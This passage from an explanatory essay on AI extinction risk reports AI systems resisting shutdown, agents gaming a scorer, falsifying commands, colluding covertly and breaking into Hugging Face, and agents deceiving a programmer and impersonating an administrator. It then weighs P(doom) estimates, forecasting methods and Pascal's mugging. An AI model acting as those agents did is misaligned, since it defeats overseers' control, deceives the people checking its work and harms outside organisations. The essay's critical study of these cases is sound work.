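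Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested shutdown more directly. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow itself to be shut down, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

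Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, offered a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The instructions told the models both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When the researchers said plainly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting shutdown. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on more models. The results varied greatly with the wording and placement of the instruction, but some models still interfered with the shutdown, in one condition up to 97% of the time.

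Ambiguity in the instructions is a good argument against the claim that o3 resisted shutdown because it feared death. It is a weaker argument against instrumental convergence, which predicts resistance only while finishing the task takes priority over shutting down. The experiments fit this prediction quite well. They also suggest that developers can often remove the behaviour by adding a sentence to the instructions, which is hard to reconcile with a drive that overcomes every precaution.

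*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025) reports an attempt by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research to train such behaviour away. The researchers taught models to reason about a set of principles against deception before acting, then looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information, in more than 180 test environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

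However, the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers changed this part of the reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if it mentioned a test and more if it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory. The treacherous turn argument predicts this difficulty, although a model can behave better in tests without a long-term plan.

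### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 the behaviour appeared outside a staged scenario. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face when they were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on the test and had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

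The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and organised large joint projects to cheat. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

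Mistakes in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the work, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never included such a check, so the agents could simply have submitted their answers. About 7% of the transcripts that METR assessed also contained small-scale falsifications, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another.

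METR's evidence has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected to these terms and wanted the kind of access that official investigators have after a plane crash.

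Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, gives a much less alarming account in his interview with Mounk. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety controls for the test, which he considers reasonable and compares to engineers cutting a car's brake line to see what happens. But he calls the company's failure to contain the test incompetent and negligent. He also says that talk of a thousand conspiring AIs is misleading because they were all one program running many times. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) similarly blames the people in charge for encouraging the behaviour and then failing to watch it.

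Kaplan is wrong on one detail, since METR reports that the agents ran on several models. But his point has some force. Copies of one model tend to act alike, so seven hundred agents provide far fewer than seven hundred independent pieces of evidence. His charge of negligence may also be fair, but the failed containment explains only how the agents were able to attack another company, not why they did.

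Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, also dislikes describing such incidents in human terms, yet he finds it hard to describe the Hugging Face attack without them. He reports two more incidents. In one, a test by the British government's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several identities to persuade a real programmer to accept harmful code. In the other, OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated its administrator. These cases make it harder to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as one company's accident, though all three began with agents escaping the limits of their environments.

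The attack matches part of what Omohundro predicted. The agents broke into other machines and gathered information and helpers, although nobody had given them these goals. But nearly all of the agents had the same goal of passing the test, so the attack is little evidence of how agents with different goals would behave. The agents also showed little sign of self-preservation. Moody quotes the METR investigator Ajeya Cotra, who found that some agents volunteered for experiments that risked failing their own tasks, and that several ended their runs early as a result. At least one agent refused to join because the attack was malicious.

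Writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the incident a major warning shot and says it might be the last. Compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, it felt to her more than halfway to a full takeover by AI. Nobody has a scale for measuring that distance, so the comparison reflects her alarm. She also expects that within six months the best agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. That forecast is more useful because people can check it in early 2027.

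### The chimpanzee comparison

Researchers have misread clever behaviour before. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the AI Security Institute compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned many signs and is said to have signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. It looked as if she had invented a new phrase, but she might simply have named the water and then the bird.

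Herbert Terrace tested such claims with another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. When he studied the video recordings, he found that Nim often imitated what his teachers had just signed. Nim rarely started a conversation, and his longer sequences mostly repeated the same few signs. Terrace had hoped to show that an ape could form sentences, but he concluded that Nim had not done so.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in much of the work on scheming. Researchers rely on striking anecdotes, describe models in terms that assume human motives, and often work without control conditions or a clear theory of what scheming is. A transcript in which a model writes "I must avoid being replaced" may reflect a plan, a role that the prompt suggested, or an imitation of similar text. Researchers can separate these possibilities only if they change one thing at a time and state beforehand which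 result would count against scheming.

The criticism does not affect all the evidence equally. The blackmail study had a control condition, and in the dispute over shutdown, Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran the kind of test Summerfield and colleagues ask for, finding that the behaviour changed when they changed the instructions. The comparison with apes also has a limit. Nim could not have had language, which was the question being studied, without understanding his signs, but a company has to deal with an agent's break-in to its computers whether or not the agent understands what it is doing. Motives matter mainly for predicting what such an agent would do next, or with more ability.

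### Early predictions that fit badly

Defenders of the risk argument have also made predictions that failed. Many of their early examples were about machines that caused disasters by taking requests too literally. In a 2007 essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined asking a device to get your mother out of a burning building as quickly as possible. The building explodes and hurls her body through the air. Chatbots today correctly interpret such a request as meaning that you want her alive.

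In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, argued that GPT-4 should have changed people's minds because it could already judge ordinary outcomes about as well as most people. In his view, developers therefore had a usable description of human values before AI became dangerous, although earlier writers had thought one would be very hard to produce.

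Yudkowsky and others replied that Barnett had misread them. They said they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about those values. Bostrom's 2014 book supports this reply. He discusses a machine that makes people happy by implanting electrodes in their brains, and says it may well understand that its programmers meant something else. Barnett answered that he had never accused them of predicting an AI too stupid to understand. He meant that people could now use the model's judgement as a target for training.

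Barnett is right that one part of the problem turned out easier than many people expected. Anyone who thought human values couldn't be expressed in usable form until machines were dangerously intelligent should be less worried now. But a good judge of outcomes only helps if the system under training can't deceive or tamper with it. The agents in July put much of their effort into fooling a scorer, which suggests that preventing this remains difficult.

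Predictions about who would build advanced AI also fared badly. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that a small team's program could improve itself until it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario that became known as the "brain in a box in a basement". The leading systems have instead come from large companies with huge data centres, and they have improved over years while the public used them. Many writers also overestimated how careful developers would be. They assumed that an advanced AI would be kept isolated and would have to persuade someone to release it, but companies connected their chatbots to the internet within months of releasing them.

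### Where does the curve end?

The most accurate forecasts of AI capability have extended past trends, and many people now use METR's measurements to do this. A model's *time horizon*, as METR defines it, is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

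The estimated doubling time of AI time horizons depends on the starting date. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month, its measured horizon was 14.5 hours, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #157*. METR later corrected its method, which reduced the figure to about 12 hours. The table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and shows how long the horizon would take to reach tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours).

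| Doubling time | Time to reach a month's work | Time to reach a year's work |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | 1.8 years |
| 131 days | 16 months | 2.6 years |
| 196 days | 24 months | 4.0 years |

Forecasters would expect AI to complete year-long tasks by the end of 2027 if they extrapolate the recent trend, or in early 2030 if they extrapolate the whole record. A theory of why AI can complete increasingly long tasks might help them choose which period to use, but without one they have to guess whether the recent acceleration will last.

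The end of the curve is even harder to predict. Suppose that a quantity x grows towards a ceiling L according to:

growth rate = r × (1 − x/L)

Here r is the rate at which x would grow without a ceiling. Growth is 1% slower than r when x is 1% of L, and 0.1% slower when x is 0.1% of L. To tell a ceiling 100 times above today's level from one 1,000 times above it, forecasters would have to detect a difference of less than one percentage point. By comparison, METR's correction changed the figure for a single model by about 17%. Measurements are also least reliable on the part of the curve that matters most, because METR considers those above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks.

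Past trends have ended both earlier and later than people expected. The aircraft speed record rose for most of the twentieth century, until an American spy plane reached about 3,500 kilometres per hour in 1976. No crewed jet has officially flown faster since. Engineers repeatedly predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would stop growing steadily, but the growth continued for decades after the first prediction. Someone who had only the two curves in 1976 could not have said which would flatten first.

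## Can the risk be given a probability?

People who discuss AI risk often compare their *P(doom)*, the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites Yampolskiy, who puts P(doom) at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who thinks it is effectively zero. The lack of past cases to count doesn't by itself rule out giving a probability, since physicists have calculated the risk of catastrophes that had never happened.

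### Atomic bombs and particle colliders

The worry at Los Alamos that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere was mainly about nitrogen. In very hot air, nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to react and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to keep the reaction going, it could spread through the atmosphere. But hot air also loses energy as radiation. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the rates of energy gain and loss. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses exceed the gains at any temperature.

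They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It fell as the air got hotter, to a low of about 1.6, at which the air would still lose energy 1.6 times as fast as the reactions supplied it. That is a thin margin, but they had deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch. Only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could have produced such temperatures, and a further process would then have drained energy from the air. They still thought further work was highly desirable, because their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiments.

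They were right to be cautious. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a later nuclear calculation that failed. In 1954, designers at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react. Fallout hit a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

Particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, raised similar fears. Some people thought the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had a good general reply, which is that cosmic rays cause such collisions all the time, often at much higher energies, and the Moon and stars are still there. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano developed this into a defence with three layers:

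- Several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once.
- If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have become stuck inside the Earth long ago, so they must be harmless.
- If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, it would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or grow so fast that cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

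An earlier safety case shows why several layers are useful. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument for its safety. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see the same thing if they had just been lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the calculation and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. As far as anyone can tell, the collider was safe even though the original argument was unsound.

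According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, although Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. That figure is too low to take literally, because the chance that a physicist has made a mistake is far greater.

AI researchers have nothing comparable to these calculations. They have no tested laws connecting how a system is trained with what it will try to do, and no natural evidence like the cosmic rays that physicists could use. They also have no useful worst case, because making the most dangerous assumptions about a superintelligence amounts to assuming that it defeats humanity. Konopinski and his colleagues knew roughly how much energy a nuclear reaction releases, so they could exaggerate the danger and still get a reassuring answer.

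### Frequency, theory and judgement

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI.

Forecasters can estimate a probability from past frequencies if they have a *reference class*, a set of similar events to count. For car accidents, an insurer can use drivers of the same age in the same city. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these is much evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that every event is unique to some degree, but they think extinction by AI is too unlike anything on record.

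Forecasters can also deduce a probability from theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts. They can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones, and use physics to estimate how large an asteroid must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The closest equivalent for AI is to assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AGI.

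The remaining option is to rely on forecasters' judgement. A weather forecaster who can't explain a hunch may still deserve trust if her past hunches were accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on everyday questions shows almost nothing about skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell from their scores which forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

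This example depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose a forecaster answers only questions about rare events and gives each a 1% chance, when the true chance is one in a million. If her figure were right, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of 300 independent events happened, so a few hundred questions could be enough to reveal her error. But the questions would have to be about things like floods and bank failures, and someone who is good at those may have no special insight into AI, which makes the lack of a reference class the more serious problem.

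*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that people often have to make do with rough numbers. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers warned that it wasn't safe to launch, though they had no large set of trials to go on. NASA couldn't avoid a decision by declaring the probability unknown, because launching and waiting were both choices. This is a good reason to use expert judgement when nothing better exists. But the engineers knew a great deal about the rocket, and nobody has examined a superintelligence.

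Hickman (2024), who discloses that she works for the forecasting site Metaculus, also defends the use of probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that giving numbers makes people accountable, because others can see who keeps making accurate predictions about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor would partly agree, since they support forecasts of AI milestones. But they object to using forecasts of extinction to justify public policy, especially policies that restrict what people may do.

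A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Another commenter asked what forecasters assume about human efforts to prevent doom when they give a P(doom). Astronomers can estimate the odds that an asteroid will hit Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. There is no such baseline for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Two forecasters who agree about everything else might say 2% and 20% because the first expects excellent safety work and the second expects very little.

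### Carlsmith's six premises

A guess is easier to examine when it is divided into parts. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided an argument about what might happen by 2070 into premises and judged the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking and persuasion, and that make plans and understand how gaining power would help them.

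| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They will have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use will seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
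| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave a reason for each number. For premise 5, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and so falls far short of the defeat of humanity. But he thought a world that had failed to prevent that much damage would be in serious trouble. He called his overall estimate of about 5% "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to over 10%.

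Small changes to the premises' probabilities have a large effect on the result. Adding 10 percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the product to 12%, and subtracting 10 points from each lowers it to 1.8%, a more than sixfold difference. Yet few people could say why premise 3 deserves 40% and not 50%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values that he found plausible, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He added that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

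The number of premises can also distort the result. Someone who is reluctant to give any premise more than 90% will give a ten-premise argument at most 35%, however strong it is. Each premise must also be judged as if all the earlier ones had come true, which is hard to imagine properly. If AI systems had already caused $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, we would have learned something alarming about how well people control them, and premise 5 would look more likely than it does today. As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he already knew his earlier answer.

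A different problem arises if we are uncertain about the probabilities themselves. Suppose an argument that a catastrophe will happen has two premises, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The average for each is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the true product is 1% in a quarter of cases, 9% in half of them and 81% in the remaining quarter, so the risk is usually much lower than 25%, though 25% is still the right figure for a single bet on whether the catastrophe will happen. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, applies this kind of reasoning to out-of-control AGI. He calculates an average risk of about 1.6%, but his main point is that such averages mislead, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

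 The spread still matters, because it shows how much people could gain by finding out which case they are in.

Dividing the argument into premises does show where new evidence would matter. If people became certain of premises 1 and 2 and changed nothing else, Carlsmith's product would rise from 5% to about 10%, so progress in AI capability can at most roughly double his estimate. Any further increase depends on whether the systems would seek power and whether people could stop them, the questions on which theory helps least.

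### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive, and describe four possibilities, each with its own difficulty.

| What saves humanity | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| *Technical plateau*: the science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy us | AI has improved quickly, and companies are spending heavily to improve it further |
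| *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the dangerous research | The whole world would have to agree, though each country could gain by going ahead |
| *Alignment*: powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us | AI and humans may compete for resources, and AI may resist human attempts to control it |
| *Oversight*: people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | No safeguard is perfect, and small risks add up |

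Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so P(doom) is the product of their chances of failing, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have failed. If someone gives each story a 50% chance of success, P(doom) is 6.25%. If they give each a 10% chance, it is about 66%, and if they give each a 90% chance, it is one in ten thousand. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who dismisses the risk must be unreasonably confident in these stories.

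*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) supports this reversal. Most people assume that humanity will survive and ask what could destroy it, while Cappelen and colleagues assume that powerful AI will destroy it and ask what could prevent that. The reversal changes who has to justify their assumption, but the mathematics is the same as Carlsmith's, since both methods multiply the chances of several things that must all go wrong. When Carlsmith restated his own premises as reasons for hope, he got the same result as before, a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

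The two methods err in opposite directions if their lists are incomplete. Carlsmith notes that AI systems could seize power without all six of his premises being true, so the product of his probabilities is a lower bound on the risk. If Cappelen and colleagues have overlooked a way to survive, their method gives too high a risk. A fifth survival story with a 50% chance of success would cut the 6.25% figure to about 3%.

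Their figure is also hard to compare with Carlsmith's, because his estimate ends in 2070 while they consider the next few thousand years, which makes oversight look much harder. If the risk of losing control is 0.1% every year, the chance of getting through two thousand years is only about 14%. But if the risk starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% of its value each year, the total never reaches 10%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it would fall so steadily, because each new capability could bring a dangerous period before safety techniques catch up. The long-term risk therefore depends heavily on how the annual risk changes, which nobody can measure yet.

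### Why forecasters disagree

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind. These were the estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
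|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The figures predate GPT-4, so they are a poor guide to current opinion, but the participants' failure to agree is still informative. The typical expert gave a risk about eight times as high as the typical superforecaster did, and few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid participants for persuading others. In a follow-up study, the researchers traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

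Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters kept their original opinions because they had so little evidence that could change their minds. They would trust the superforecasters more, since people trained in forecasting have often done better than experts in the subject. However, researchers established this mostly with questions about events such as elections and wars, where forecasters soon find out whether they were right.

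Both groups may also be biased by who joins them. Many AI researchers entered the field because they expected AI to change the world, and forecasters who worry about extinction may be more likely to take part in such tournaments. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that other biases could make forecasters underestimate the risk, but they set these aside because they think people who want restrictions should have to prove their case. Placing the burden of proof there doesn't make low estimates more accurate.

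Larger surveys have the same difficulty. Field cites an AI Impacts survey of thousands of AI researchers, in which roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. Critics point out that worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Averaging many answers removes errors that differ from person to person, but not a bias that most respondents share.

Field ran his own survey to find out why experts disagree. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 took part. Their opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

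This division matches the premise Ngo was least confident in, that future systems will pursue large-scale goals of their own. It also explains why arguments about P(doom) so often end without agreement. Premise 4 of Carlsmith's argument will seem bizarre to someone who pictures AI as a tool and natural to someone who pictures it as an agent.

Field found that many experts barely knew the arguments. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the differences in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers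 in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, which also supported Field's research.

When Field had participants read a short passage about AI, their opinions hardly changed, whether the passage was a warning from a leading researcher or an ordinary news article. The clusters were also less distinct than their names suggest. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate them, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, since a risk can be smaller than people claim and still large enough to work on.

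### The chance that the argument is wrong

An argument for a probability might itself contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues show how to take this into account:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

- X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument is sound.
- P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. This is the figure the argument provides.
- P(not A) is the chance that the argument is flawed.
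- P(X | not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if it is flawed.

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1 in 100. The case where the report is sound adds about one in a billion to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. The overall risk is therefore about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times what the report claims, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

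A 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on it. One of the collider safety arguments had around 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

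The same formula applies to confident predictions of doom. Suppose an argument implies a 99% probability that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Suppose also that the risk is 5%, roughly Carlsmith's original figure, if the argument is flawed.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Overall probability of doom |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 90% | 14% |

To keep the overall probability above 95%, a believer has to put the chance of a flaw in the argument at about 4% or less. That much confidence is hard to justify when several steps are disputed, no experiment can check the conclusion, and some earlier predictions from the same tradition have failed. But a sceptic who is 90% sure that the argument is flawed still gets an overall probability of 14%.

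Confidently low estimates have the same problem. An optimist who gives every survival story a 90% chance arrives at a risk of one in ten thousand. If there is a 10% chance that this reasoning is flawed, and the risk in that case is again 5%, the overall risk is about 0.5%, or fifty times higher. Allowing for flawed reasoning changes mid-range estimates much less. Whether a risk as low as one in 100,000 should influence what people do is a separate question, similar to the one raised by Pascal's Wager.

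The formula can't supply a P(doom), because someone still has to choose P(X | not A). Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest term to estimate, even for a collider. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, no model can be used to estimate the risk if that model is wrong. The 5% in these examples is a guess, and replacing it with 0.01% or 50% would give very different answers.

Ord and colleagues recommend finding independent arguments for the same conclusion, as Giddings and Mangano did. If three arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. Arguments about AI are rarely this independent. Carlsmith's premises, the chess comparison and the theorems about power all assume that advanced systems will be agents with goals, so they all fail if that assumption is wrong. Many reassuring arguments depend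 just as heavily on the assumption that AI will remain a tool.

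## Is worry about AI extinction a form of Pascal's Wager?

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God even though nobody can prove that God exists. Critics often accuse people who worry about AI of making the same kind of argument, in which the imagined loss is so large that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. The accusation fits some arguments about AI much better than others.

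### The Wager

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Pascal's Wager* sets out Pascal's main argument as a decision table, where ∞ stands for the infinite reward of heaven and f₁, f₂ and f₃ can be any finite values.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

If p is the probability that God exists, the expected values are:

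wager for God: p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞

wager against God: p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃ = a finite number

In Pascal's argument, wagering for God is the better bet whenever the probability that God exists is greater than zero. Pascal began by treating God's existence as a coin toss, with a probability of one half, and then saw that the exact number made no difference. By his reasoning, someone who is 99.9999% sure that there is no God should make the same bet as someone who is undecided.

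Pascal had the Catholic God in mind, but the argument works as well for other gods. In 1746 Denis Diderot remarked, "An Imam could reason just as well this way." The philosopher J. L. Mackie added the Mormons and the worshippers of Odin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* discusses the possibility of a god who punishes people for wagering on him and rewards those who refuse. The table then needs a column for every possible god, and both rows contain infinities. Some defenders reply that people should bet on the most probable god, but that requires weighing the evidence for each religion, which the Wager was supposed to make unnecessary.

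The infinite reward is a problem even if we consider only one god. If you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads, your expected value is the same as if you wagered for God outright, because half of infinity is still infinity. The philosophers Antony Duff and Alan Hájek point out that the same goes for any plan that leaves some chance of ending up a believer. Even going for a hamburger instead has infinite expected value, as long as you might still convert one day. Expected value therefore gives no reason to prefer the Wager to any of these plans. Other critics doubt that any reward could be infinitely valuable to a human being. If heaven has a large but finite value, a small enough p defeats the argument.

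### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, described a version without infinities. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if you refuse. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers:

- 3^3 is 27.
- 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion.
- 3^^^3 is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, about 7.6 trillion layers high.
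- 3^^^^3 is larger again by a similar leap.

You would naturally think the stranger is lying. But suppose you set probabilities by Occam's razor, as in the formula for universal intelligence, so that each extra bit in a hypothesis halves its probability. If the magic powers take 10,000 bits to describe, the probability is one divided by a number with about 3,000 digits. That is nowhere near small enough to offset 3^^^3 deaths, a number with too many digits to write out even with all the atoms in the known universe. The stranger can also add another arrow, which takes only a few more bits and makes the threat unimaginably worse. The expected number of deaths therefore stays enormous, and on this calculation you should pay.

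Yudkowsky worried that, while a person would laugh at the stranger, an AI built to maximise expected value might let a prankster's threat override everything else. He said he would sooner doubt his understanding of rationality than hand over the money, and admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. One commenter suggested that the possibilities cancel out, since paying could just as easily cause the deaths. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. With so many lives at stake, even a very slight imbalance is enough to favour paying.

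*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the idea into a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who offers a reward for his wallet. Pascal thinks 2,000 days of happy life are twice as good as 1,000, sets no upper limit on value, and doesn't mind risk or delay. Suppose he thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers. If the mugger promises a thousand quadrillion happy days, handing over the wallet brings an expected thousand happy days, far more than the money could buy. The mugger can make up for a lower probability by promising more days.

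### What refusing the mugger costs

In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, almost everyone agrees that Pascal should keep his wallet, but it is much harder to find a decision rule that supports this choice without supporting bad choices in other cases.

Philosophers call the view that implies he should pay *fanaticism*. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* defines it as the claim that, for any probability above zero, however low, and any modest good you could have for certain, there is some larger but still finite good that you should prefer to pursue at that probability. A standard example, retold in *Summary*, a digest of work by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, is a choice between two charities to which you could give $2,000. One will certainly save a person from dying of malaria. The other researches positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has a tiny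 chance of eventually bringing an astronomical number of happy lives into existence. A fanatic would give the money to positronium research if the number of lives were large enough.

The obvious alternative, ignoring any probability below some cut-off such as one in a trillion, has two problems. First, an enormous reward could outweigh everything else at a probability just above the cut-off but count for nothing just below it. Second, small risks add up. If a trillion people each ignored an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%.

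Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2021), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe how a series of sensible trades can lead to fanaticism. You begin with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving you ten years. That seems a good trade. He then keeps offering new swaps, each for a ticket with ten times the reward and 99.9% of the previous chance.

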